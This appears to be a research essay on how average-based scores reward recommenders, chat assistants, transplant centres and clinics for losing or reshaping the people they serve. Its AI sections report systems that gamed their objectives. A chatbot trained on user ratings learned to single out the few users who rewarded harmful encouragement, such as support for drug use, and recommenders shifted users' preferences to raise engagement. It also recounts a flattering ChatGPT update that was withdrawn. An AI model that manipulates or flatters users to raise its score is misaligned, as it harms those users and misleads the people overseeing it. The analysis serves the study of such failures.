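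Real training methods are not optimal, which can allow groups to coexist. For example, two groups' data may bias a method in opposite directions, so that the biases cancel when it trains on both. Saig and Rosenfeld tested coexistence using sets of images to represent groups of users. When one group consisted of ordinary photographs and the other of mirror images, a model trained on equal numbers of both was 93.5% accurate, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on one group alone. The mixture was still unstable, but in a simulation the researchers stabilised it by reversing the groups' proportions in training, so that a group with 60% of the users counted as 40%. In another test, with handwritten digits and deliberately wrong labels, the mixture was stable without intervention.

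When two groups' data complement each other, an operator who cares only about average accuracy has a reason to keep both. But one group may still disappear if each group's growth depends on the accuracy it receives.

Groups can also vanish when the system learns nothing. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how recommenders and their users change each other. In one simulation, a platform begins with 495 users who each have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and a second group of 505 who each have a 50% chance. Anyone who receives none leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, whose chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current share of users.

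Under these rules, the first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds, and keeps falling. The overall share of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% toward 50%, although nobody's chances have improved. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar simulation in which one group ends up with 8.9% of the users.

De Pasquale and colleagues recommend pursuing fairness over time instead of imposing it on each recommendation, because a correction at one moment doesn't stop the feedback loop. They argue that this could also benefit platforms, because fewer users would leave.

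### When quality and the number of users rise together

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, presents a model in which a platform cannot raise its long-run average recommendation quality by losing users. The same number of newcomers arrives each period. A user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations they receive, from 0 to 1, and e is their loyalty, which the platform can't observe. Ma proves that once arrivals and departures balance, average quality is higher than before if and only if the number of users is also higher.

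The reason is easiest to see if e is zero for everyone. Suppose 100 people arrive each period and the platform has N users with average quality q̄. Departures are N(1 − q̄), which must equal 100, so N = 100/(1 − q̄). A higher average therefore means more users.

But the platform can still gain by neglecting one group to serve another better. The next table assumes that each group makes up 50 of the 100 newcomers.

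| Quality for group A | Quality for group B | Users in A | Users in B | Average quality, current users | Average quality, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 250 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 500 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The second policy produces a higher average and 100 more users in total, even though it drives away most of group B and gives the typical newcomer worse recommendations.

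Ma is mainly concerned that short tests can mislead. Companies usually judge a new algorithm with an *A/B test*, which compares it with the old one on random samples of current users. In Ma's simulation, a new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for a poorly served segment and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for a well-served one. At first, average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and fewer users leave. In the long run, average quality falls to 0.611 and the platform has 3.5% fewer users. The well-served segment makes up three-quarters of the users because its members stay longer, so its losses take time to accumulate.

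Ma considers this a harmful change that a test would wrongly approve. But newcomers divide equally between the segments, and the average quality they receive rises from 0.50 to 0.57. A platform that waited for the long-run figures would reject an algorithm that serves newcomers better on average.

Ma's theorem depends on a constant flow of newcomers and on a chance of leaving that falls linearly as quality rises. Suppose instead that 20% of users leave each period if quality is at least 0.6, and that all of them leave if it is lower. With 50 newcomers per group each period and qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the platform has 500 users and an average quality of 0.70. If quality for the second group drops to 0.5, the platform shrinks to 300 users and its average rises to 0.75, even though nobody gets better recommendations. The theorem can also fail if newcomers resemble existing users, as in De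 Pasquale and colleagues' simulation. Ma adds that the analysis doesn't fit monopolies whose users can't easily leave, or platforms that are growing quickly or change too often to stabilize.

When the average counts everyone who arrives, losing people no longer raises it, but a service may still serve some of them badly to increase the average. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave after the first recommendation they dislike. The first type likes one category 95% of the time, and the second type likes it 10% of the time. Both types like another category about 80% of the time. Always recommending the first category produces an average of 9.55 likes per arriving user, compared with 4.01 for always recommending the second. But the first type averages 19 likes and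 the second about 0.1, and almost half of all users leave after a single recommendation.

Leaving can benefit the users who go. In a simulation in *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025), users with unusual tastes could move to a recommender designed for them. They were better off there and never switched back.

### Evidence from real platforms

Researchers have modelled who leaves platforms much more often than they have measured it on real ones. The closest recent evidence is *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 410 million interactions on a large commercial music service. It classed users as popular-heavy or niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with popular or niche items, respectively, and counted anyone inactive for 30 days as having left. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with a quarter of the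 popular-heavy ones.

The attrition models would predict this, but it doesn't show that poor recommendations caused the difference. People with niche tastes might use several music services or listen less regularly. However, users who left tended to click on items further down their recommendation lists, which suggests that the ranking suited them less well.

Shashidhar and colleagues also built a model in which users visit more often after a good recommendation and less often after a bad one. They prove that the two groups can't both disengage at once, and that both will stay if the system can separate their features clearly enough. If the groups look more alike, one starts to disengage once the other's share of users passes a threshold. This threshold moves as users respond. In one simulation with equal groups, it began at 53% and both groups became more active, but it then fell to 49%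 and one group drifted away. Early signs of healthy retention can therefore be misleading. When the researchers fitted the model to the music data, their simulation predicted that niche users would disengage, but they did not observe this change in the service's actual user base.

A field experiment at Netflix gives some reason to doubt that better algorithms must favour majority tastes. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the project, studied 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept a frozen version of the recommender while the rest received each improvement as it came out. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most niche. Random assignment makes this stronger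 causal evidence than the music data. However, the result concerns which titles people watch, so subscribers with the most unusual tastes could still be leaving at a higher rate.

Aridor and colleagues also point out that better recommendations can lower the average match between viewers and what they watch, because some people who would otherwise watch nothing start watching titles they like only moderately.

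## Learning systems that gain by changing their user base

In the attrition models, badly served users leave as a side effect of training, and the system is not rewarded for their departure. Some training methods do reward the system for such departures. If a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can rise because it predicts better or because its users have become easier to predict. Whether it learns to predict better or to make its users more predictable depends on how engineers train it and how they choose between versions.

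Krueger and colleagues call any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. Some systems are meant to cause such a change. A good collision alarm, for example, makes drivers brake, which prevents some of the crashes it predicts.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A recommender's incentive to drive users away is *present* if doing so would raise its score, even if the incentive doesn't affect what it learns. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner (the algorithm in training) if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it does drive users away.

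A recommender that adjusts itself after every click, using only the error on that click, gets no credit if next month's audience is easier to predict, so the incentive to change its audience is normally hidden from it. It may still drive users away by accident, as the speech recogniser did. Even when the incentive is revealed, a learner may fail to pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which recommendations make people leave, or because another strategy raises its score more.

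When a recommender keeps users who are hard to serve well, it is difficult to tell whether training didn't reveal the incentive to drive them away or the recommender just wasn't good enough to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tests so simple that any learner should act on the incentive if it was revealed.

### Two simple tests

In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number but removes the error caused by variation in the second. If both numbers have a variance of 1, the total expected squared error falls from 2 to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it makes the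 worse prediction to get an easier next round.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner half a point more than cooperating in the current round but a full point less in the next. The researchers instructed the learner to consider only the current reward, so it passes if it defects. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve its circumstances later.

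Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, and it can also vary settings such as the learning rate. Learners now often failed, even though the definition of a good score had not changed. Failures were especially common when the population was large and the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to sacrifice present reward, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

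The obvious explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over several rounds, so it favors those that give up reward in one round to gain more before the evaluation ends. A different outer loop, which adjusted learners to increase their total reward over each interval, failed only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if this explanation is right.

But population-based training failed even when it selected learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues think it was exploiting a correlation between a learner's successive choices. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. Selecting on the latest reward alone can therefore favour cooperators.

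The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly cooperated by the end of 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so its experience was mostly of cooperation being rewarded after cooperation and defection being punished after defection. It learned to cooperate only when the researchers started it with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a favourable first round, and otherwise it always defected.

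The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so when a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Rotation reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although populations of ten with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With rotation, no Q-learning run settled into cooperation.

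### A simulated news site

To see whether the same thing could happen in a recommender, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

1. The simulation draws a visitor, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses the top article.
3. The visitor clicks on an article according to their type's interests, and the recommender learns from the click.
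4. That type's loyalty rises or falls depending on how much it likes the top article.
5. That type's interest in the top article's subject increases.

Twenty recommenders ran in parallel, each on its own copy of the site and starting with the same users. In half the trials, an outer loop replaced the four least accurate recommenders with copies of the four most accurate every ten steps.

After a few hundred steps, the user base had usually narrowed to a single type of user. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and those interests changed more overall.

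Faster change could be a result of faster learning, since a recommender that predicts people's preferences well will gain their loyalty sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those from the outer loop had changed their users more than the others had, while below 60% they had changed them less. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. This is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because having an audience of one type itself raises accuracy.

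Rotating recommenders among copies of the site did not work. The copies soon had different audiences, so a recommender that moved to another copy was serving users whose interests it hadn't learned. Rotation mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and it made no noticeable difference to how much the users changed when there was one. To use rotation, a real service would need several separate groups of users that stayed similar to one another, which its own recommendations would tend to prevent.

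The simulation can't show how often real news sites lose readers in this way. The researchers built in the effects on loyalty and interests, so the users would have changed under any recommender. The results also depend on the types being about equally common at the start and on the user base changing faster than people's interests. The experiments do show that a selection step can change what a system learns, even if its score and the training of each learner stay the same. An engineer who has confirmed that a recommender is short-sighted can't assume it will stay short-sighted after a colleague automates the tuning.

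### Choosing versions by live results

Companies run a slower version of this outer loop whenever they test several models on real users and keep the one with the best results. Suppose a news site has 1,000 readers, 300 of whom have unusual tastes, and tests a new model on a comparable group of 1,000. The new model predicts everyone's clicks slightly less accurately and puts off most of the readers with unusual tastes.

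| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 700 mainstream readers | 80% | 79% |
| Accuracy, 300 unusual readers | 50% | 45% |
| Average accuracy on the first day | 71% | 68.8% |
| Unusual readers remaining after a month | 300 | 100 |
| Average accuracy after a month | 71% | 74.8% |

The new model serves every reader worse than the current one, so a company that compares them on the first day keeps the current model. If it compares them after a month, it chooses the new model, which scores better because it has lost readers. This can happen even if both models learned only to predict the next click. If the company then trains its next model from the winner, the effect can build up.

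A single learner can get the same credit if engineers train it to maximise results over a month instead of on the next click. But a long horizon rewards driving people away only if the long-run score is something like an average. If the site used the total number of correct predictions, with one click per reader, the new model would score 598 after a month against 710 for the current one, so a longer horizon would train the system to keep its readers.

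### Changing what users want

Long horizons can also reward a system for changing the tastes of users who stay. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in a simulation where nobody leaves, so a system could gain from changing its users only by changing their preferences. The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose less randomly, which lets a recommender engage them more.

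The researchers compared a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that maximises engagement over time. They then asked how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had never changed, or had changed only as they would under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
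|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. Judged by users' original preferences, what it showed them had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. In the last row, the researchers added the other two measures to the training objective, which removed most of the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%.

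Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on this incentive, and that real preferences may behave differently. Their remedy also requires estimating preferences that nobody can observe. In the simulation, a model trained on past choices estimated these preferences well enough to rank the penalised long-horizon recommender above the unpenalised one.

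Language models can learn to influence users too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them while treating the rest normally. The mix of users was fixed, so the chatbot raised its score by adapting to its existing users.

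### Chat assistants in use

Developers of chat assistants now train on users' reactions and choose between versions by testing them on live users. The most detailed public account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared versions in seven-day tests on randomly assigned users and reported two main measures. *Breadth* is the share of days on which a user engaged, averaged over all assigned users. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

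Depth is therefore an average objective, and the model can affect how many people are counted in the average. Suppose that of 100 people assigned to a version, 40 send 50 messages each in the week, 40 send ten each and 20 send none. Those who send any messages send 30 on average. If a new version makes 20 of the light users stop sending messages, the average rises to about 37, although nobody sends more messages.

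Breadth provides a check because it counts everyone assigned. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on both measures, and one of the best raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Losing light users is unlikely to explain all of these gains. But breadth can also rise when the number of users falls, if those who remain come back more often. For example, 60 people who engage on two days each produce 120 days of use, and 50 people who engage on three days each produce 150. Nie and colleagues don't report how many people stopped using each version.

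Their training process also resembles the repeated retraining in the attrition models. Training on conversations with the latest model increased depth by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with earlier versions, so each new model learns mostly from people who were still talking to the previous one. The developers partly counteract this by adjusting the sample for language, region and conversation length, sometimes to match preset targets instead of current traffic. They also look for groups the model serves badly. After finding that it often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, they collected extra examples and cut the failure rate on a set of difficult cases from 75% to 1.5%. Such repairs work against attrition, provided the affected users haven't left before the developers notice the problem.

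OpenAI had a different problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when it released an update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the company went ahead partly because users in a small live test liked the model, although some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off. Users in the test were also more likely to come back daily, according to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

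Flattery can explain both results even if no users left. Platformer describes a study in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour and said they were more likely to ask those chatbots for advice again. The model was also in general release for only three days, so departures had little time to change ChatGPT's user base. The episode is good evidence that ratings and return visits can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that OpenAI's choice of model changed who used ChatGPT.

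OpenAI's stated goals include counts of users, which fall when people leave. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it doesn't judge success by time spent but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The Decoder reports that the company aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of 2025. Losing dissatisfied users doesn't help the company meet a target like that, though it could still meet the target by replacing them.

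A new version can suit some users better than others. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, the model behind the flattery episode, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, and reports that many were angry, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune doesn't report how many left. Even if the user base changed afterwards, the cause would be hard to identify. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that the balance of men and women among users is shifting and that personal use is growing, which could happen as any product spreads.

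### Whose feedback counts

Few users rate anything, and those who do are not typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that people mostly respond when something has delighted them or, much more often, gone wrong. In one deployed system they cite, 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of responses were good. In their own simulations, the plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points.

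Dissatisfied people tend to be over-represented in feedback from current users, which makes ratings more sensitive to their departure. Suppose an assistant has 900 satisfied users, 1% of whom submit a rating, and 100 dissatisfied users, 10% of whom do. The developer receives nine positive ratings and ten negative ones, or 47% positive. If half the dissatisfied users stop using the assistant, the developer receives nine positive ratings and five negative ones, or 64% positive. The score rises by 17 points, while the true share of satisfied users rises by less than five.

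Morandi and Viswanathan correct for unrepresentative ratings by estimating quality for each topic and weighting the topics by their share of all conversations. With some prior knowledge of how often people give each kind of rating, their best method produced estimates within 4 to 13 points of the true values. But the weights come from current conversations, so the method can't recover the views of people who have left. If a topic disappears along with the users who asked about it, its weight falls to zero.

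Positive reactions have a different bias. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's general assistant to earn heart reactions, which users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts are most common in a few kinds of use, including personal writing and conversations where people bond with the assistant. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness score fell 16%. It also said "bye" about four times as often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

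The heart rate is an average over messages, so it could rise if people who want companionship sent more messages and people who want help with a spreadsheet sent fewer. That can't fully explain the 28% rise, because the rate also rose within individual uses, especially role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. However, the researchers don't report whether the people within each use stayed the same. They find that new users who give more hearts on their first day are more likely to be active in their second week, so the people whose reactions shape the model are also more likely to stay. This is a correlation, and enthusiastic people might give more hearts and stay longer whatever the model was like.

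None of these studies separates the effect of flattery on users who stay from the effect of dissatisfied users dropping out of the average. There is good evidence that chat assistants learn to please their users, but the idea that their scores also rise when displeased users leave is still an inference from the recommender models and the way companies calculate scores. Companies could test it with data they probably already have, since a live test begins with a list of the people assigned to each version, and many of them will have rated the assistant before. If the people who stay with the new version gave higher ratings before the test than those who stay with the old one, part of the new version's advantage comes from who left.

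## Fixed cohorts and intention-to-treat

When a company tests two versions of a chat assistant, it lists who will get each one before either version can drive anyone away. It can therefore score a version on everyone assigned to it, including those who have since stopped using it. Such a list is an *intake cohort*, a list of the people eligible for a service, made before the provider can influence who is on it. *Fixed-cohort evaluation* scores outcomes over the whole list, including people whom the provider later refuses, drops or loses.

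If the list has N people and uᵢ is the outcome of person i, the score is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N.

The provider's actions can change the outcomes, but not N. Switching policies therefore changes the score by the average change in outcome among the same N people, so the score can't rise unless at least one of them does better. With N fixed, an average and a sum also rank policies the same way.

If an evaluator scores the hypothetical heart clinic on all 100 candidates, refusing the twenty high-risk patients lowers its score from 94.4% to 88.4%. Sending them to a better heart centre raises it to 95.4%, so the clinic gets credit for the referral. Dranove and colleagues applied the same idea by counting everyone admitted with a heart attack.

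The rule also gives a clinic with time for only 80 operations a reason to choose the patients who would benefit most from surgery, which means treating all 20 high-risk patients and 60 of the others. The evaluator still only has to record who survived. But a rise in the score guarantees only that somebody on the list has gained, and the 20 low-risk patients who miss out have slightly worse prospects than they would with surgery.

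### Intention-to-treat in clinical trials

Medical researchers use a version of this rule called *intention-to-treat*. They analyse each patient as a member of the group that patient was first assigned to, whatever treatment the patient went on to take. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and leaving people out afterwards can undo that.

Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo, and the drug does nothing for the disease. Each group contains 70 fairly fit patients, 80% of whom recover, and 30 frail ones, 30% of whom recover. In the drug group, 20 of the frail patients stop taking the drug because of its unpleasant side effects.

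| Method of counting | Recovered, drug | Recovered, comparison | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as first assigned | 65 of 100 (65%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | None |
| Only those who completed treatment | 59 of 80 (73.8%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 8.8 points |
| Those who stopped the drug moved to the comparison group | 59 of 80 (73.8%) | 71 of 120 (59.2%) | 14.6 points |

Of the three methods, only intention-to-treat analysis gives the right answer. Per-protocol analysis makes a useless drug look effective because it excludes the patients who quit, and the drug caused those least likely to recover to quit. As-treated analysis also counts those patients in the comparison group.

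The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in the 1960s, is the classic real case. Among men assigned to clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, about 15% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with about 25% of those who took less. The placebo group had a similar gap, about 15% compared with 28%, so men who reliably took their capsules were evidently healthier or more careful in other ways. When all the men assigned to each group were counted, the two groups died at nearly the same rate.

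Intention-to-treat dilutes real effects. If the drug raised recovery by ten percentage points among the 80 patients who kept taking it, the trial would show a benefit of eight points. A patient who is sure she can tolerate the drug would rather know the ten-point figure. But the eight-point figure is the right one for a doctor deciding whether to offer the drug, since some patients will stop taking it. A service should likewise be judged by a figure that includes the people who leave, because losing a fifth of the people it takes on is part of how well it performs.

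### Ratios that mislead in online experiments

Online experiments also begin with random assignment, but many of the scores companies then compute are ratios whose denominators can change. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta et al., 2017) describes cases from Microsoft, which runs thousands of these experiments a year.

In one experiment, the MSN home page began opening links in a new browser tab, and its average loading time rose by 8.3%. The average rose because total page loads fell by 7.8% and the missing loads were mostly fast ones, not because the page had become slower. Readers of the old version often returned with the back button, which reloaded the home page quickly from the browser's memory. In the new version the home page stayed open in its own tab, so they didn't need to reload it.

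In another experiment, Dmitriev and colleagues moved a block of links from near the bottom of the page to a higher position. The block's click rate fell by 40% because the number of times it appeared on readers' screens rose by 200%, while clicks rose by only 74%. Revenue also rose, and they count the experiment as a success.

They recommend reporting the numerator and denominator separately whenever a team uses a ratio. They also prefer to calculate a score for each user and then average over users, because the experimenters control how many users are in each group. This helps, but the click rate above was already an average over users, and the new layout could still change the denominator of each user's rate. A fixed list of people therefore doesn't protect a score if each person's outcome is itself a ratio whose denominator the treatment can change.

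A first check is whether each group still has the expected number of users. When MSN increased the slides in its picture show from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall, and the group that saw the new version was smaller than it should have been. The experimenters had fixed the list of users properly at the start, but the extra slides made some readers so active that an automatic filter classified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. After the team adjusted the filter, the results showed a large increase in engagement.

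Dividing users into groups can cause the same problem. In a test of Bing's search ranking, visits per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of extra link and among those who didn't, but did not change significantly overall. The new ranking had moved some users from one group to the other. Groups based on something recorded before the test would avoid this problem.

### Transplant waiting lists

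US regulators now count patients from an earlier stage of care when they evaluate transplant centres. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting lists, used to identify weak centres only by the survival of patients and their new organs a year after the operation (OPTN, 2021). This measure left out patients who died on the waiting list and those whom the centre had removed from it as too sick.

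In 2007, Medicare introduced rules under which transplant centres with poor results could lose their funding. *Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity* (Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues, 2016) followed 90,765 people waiting for a liver at 102 centres between 2002 and 2012. Removals for being too sick jumped by 16% when the rules took effect, then kept rising by 3% a quarter, a rate that would double them in about six years. Centres removed 4,300 patients for this reason between mid-2007 and 2012, compared with 2,311 in the previous five years, according to UMass Medical School (2016).

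The rules applied to the whole country at once, so the study has no unaffected centres for comparison. Doctors also have no agreed definition of "too sick to transplant", and some removals surely spared dying people a futile operation. Still, a gradual change in medicine would not easily explain the sudden jump. The researchers found no significant change in deaths within a year of a transplant, which is surprising if centres were removing their riskiest patients. Many of those patients may have been likely to do about as well as the people who stayed on the list, in which case removing them led to deaths without improving the score.

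OPTN's board approved a broader set of measures in December 2021 and phased them in between July 2022 and July 2024. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) scores each centre on these measures as the ratio of its actual results to those expected for similar patients or organs. OPTN reviews a centre if its ratio is more likely than not to be past a set threshold. The table combines the counting rules in SRTR's *Technical Methods for the Program-Specific Reports* (2026) with the review thresholds in its *For Transplant Center Professionals*.

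| Measure | Who or what counts | Effect of delisting a dying patient | Threshold for review, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ survival at 90 days, and from then to one year | People who had a transplant | Patient never enters the count | Above 2.25 times expected failures |
| Deaths before transplant | Everyone on the list during a two-year period | Death still counts | Above 1.75 times expected deaths |
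| Offer acceptance | Organ offers to people on the list | No more offers for the centre to decline | Below 0.30 times expected acceptances |
| Deaths after listing | Everyone listed, before and after transplant | Death still counts | None |

For deaths before transplant, SRTR keeps following patients after a centre takes them off the list. It stops if they have a transplant or transfer elsewhere, or 60 days after a removal for recovery. It also looks for deaths in national records, so a centre can't improve its figure by losing touch with people. The measure of deaths after listing is closer still to intention-to-treat, since neither a transplant nor a transfer ends the count. SRTR publishes that figure, but it does not trigger a review.

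Even so, delisting rose again. *Association of a new waitlist mortality metric with likelihood of delisting* (Ross-Driscoll, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared kidney candidates before and after the board's decision. The rate of removal for being too sick rose by 25%, and the rate for miscellaneous reasons by 34%. The increases were larger among Black candidates.

Centres had little to gain on the new death measure by removing people from the waiting list, since their deaths still count, so the measure may not explain the removals. The earlier period ran from June 2020 to the end of 2021, during the pandemic, which makes it a poor baseline. The same reform also introduced the offer-acceptance measure, and a centre that declines most offers for a frail patient improves that score by taking the patient off the list. Alternatively, staff may not have known that SRTR still counts deaths after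 removal. Deaths on the waiting list fell by 20% over the same period, but that figure covers only people still on the list, so it would also fall if centres had removed those closest to death.

Centres can also change the denominator of the offer acceptance measure. A centre can decline an organ for many of its patients at once, which saves time while the organ is still usable. According to OPTN (2025), members of its standards committee worried that centres were doing this less often to protect their acceptance scores, which would mean more calls before an organ was accepted. The committee asked for data on kidney offers to check. SRTR also excludes organs that nobody accepts, so refusing one of them doesn't lower a centre's score.

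OPTN has meanwhile relaxed the old measure. In *Update Criteria for Post-Transplant Graft Survival Metrics* (Shepherd, 2024), its standards committee proposed raising the adult threshold for organ failures from 1.75 to 2.25 times the expected number. On that year's data, the change would have cut warnings from 42 to 14. The committee hoped that centres would then accept more difficult organs, though its literature review had found no definitive evidence that fear of being reviewed makes centres cautious. The literature review went back only five years, so it did not include Dolgin and colleagues' study.

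### Births per egg retrieval

Patients drop out at every stage of in vitro fertilisation. A woman takes hormones, doctors collect her eggs and fertilise them, and they transfer an embryo to the womb if one develops well enough. Clinics used to advertise births per embryo transfer, which leaves out everyone who never reached the last stage. The main US reports now emphasise births per *intended egg retrieval*. This measure counts every cycle a woman begins to have eggs collected, even if the clinic cancels it, and includes births from later transfers of frozen embryos from the same retrieval.

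The difference matters when clinics choose which embryos to transfer. In this invented example, two clinics have similar patients, but the second transfers only the most promising embryos and discards the rest.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended retrievals | 100 | 100 |
| Embryo transfers | 70 | 50 |
| Births | 28 | 25 |
| Births per transfer | 40% | 50% |
| Births per intended retrieval | 28% | 25% |

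Clinic B has the better rate per transfer but sends three fewer women home with a baby. It might still be the better choice for some women, since its patients go through fewer failed transfers, but a woman choosing a clinic should know both figures.

Because the newer measure counts retrievals instead of women, a clinic can improve its rate by discouraging a woman whose first retrieval failed from trying again. Her second attempt would probably have a below-average chance of success. A measure that followed women from their first treatment through every attempt would remove that advantage. Neither measure counts a woman whom the clinic turns away at the first consultation.

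### Income by country of birth

National income per head is an average over current residents, so migration can change it even if nobody who stays becomes richer or poorer. *Income per Natural* (Clemens and Pritchett, 2008) proposes averaging instead over everyone born in a country, wherever they now live.

Suppose 100 people are born in a poor country. Eighty earn $1,000 a year and twenty earn $3,000, for an average of $1,400. If the twenty move abroad and earn $15,000 each, income per resident falls to $1,000, while income per natural rises to $3,800. Conversely, a government that expelled its poorest citizens would raise income per resident, but the later earnings of those expelled would still count in income per natural.

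The choice of denominator makes a large difference in practice. Outside the Beltway's *Income Per Natural* quotes the paper's estimates that 43 million people live in a group of countries where income per natural is 50% higher than income per resident, and that the gap is more than 10% for 1.1 billion people.

Birthplace is a good basis for a list because nobody can change it afterwards. But the average income of people born in a country is a poor measure of how well its government is doing, since much of an emigrant's income depends on the country that let them in. It also leaves out immigrants, so a state could treat foreign workers terribly without lowering its average. A government can still influence how many children its residents have, and a list made in advance can't include people who may never exist.

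### Selection before the list begins

If refusing a listed patient hurts the score, a provider can try to keep that patient off the list. The heart clinic could ask family doctors not to refer high-risk patients. Its list would then contain 80 people, 98% of whom survive, and the evaluator would see nothing wrong.

Transplant researchers raised this worry before the new measures arrived. In *Failure to Account for Critical Candidate Characteristics Significantly Biases Kidney Transplant Center Report Cards*, Kayler and Schold (2015) warned that judging centres by how quickly listed patients get a transplant may discourage centres from listing vulnerable people, unless the calculation adjusts for characteristics that delay a transplant. In *Dramatic Shifts in Prognosis, Outcomes and Baseline Risk*, Schold, Poggio and colleagues found that the people US centres added to the kidney list became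 healthier, on average, over fifteen years. They name selection, regulatory oversight and better treatment as likely influences, but the trend alone can't show how much each contributed.

An evaluator can make the list harder to manipulate by starting it earlier, for instance with everyone in the district diagnosed with heart disease. But the clinic's work then has less effect on the score, which makes the score less informative about the clinic. If the district has 1,000 such people, including the clinic's 100 candidates, six extra deaths lower the score by 0.6 points instead of six. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide a change that small, and the clinic could fairly complain that most of the score depends on other people's work.

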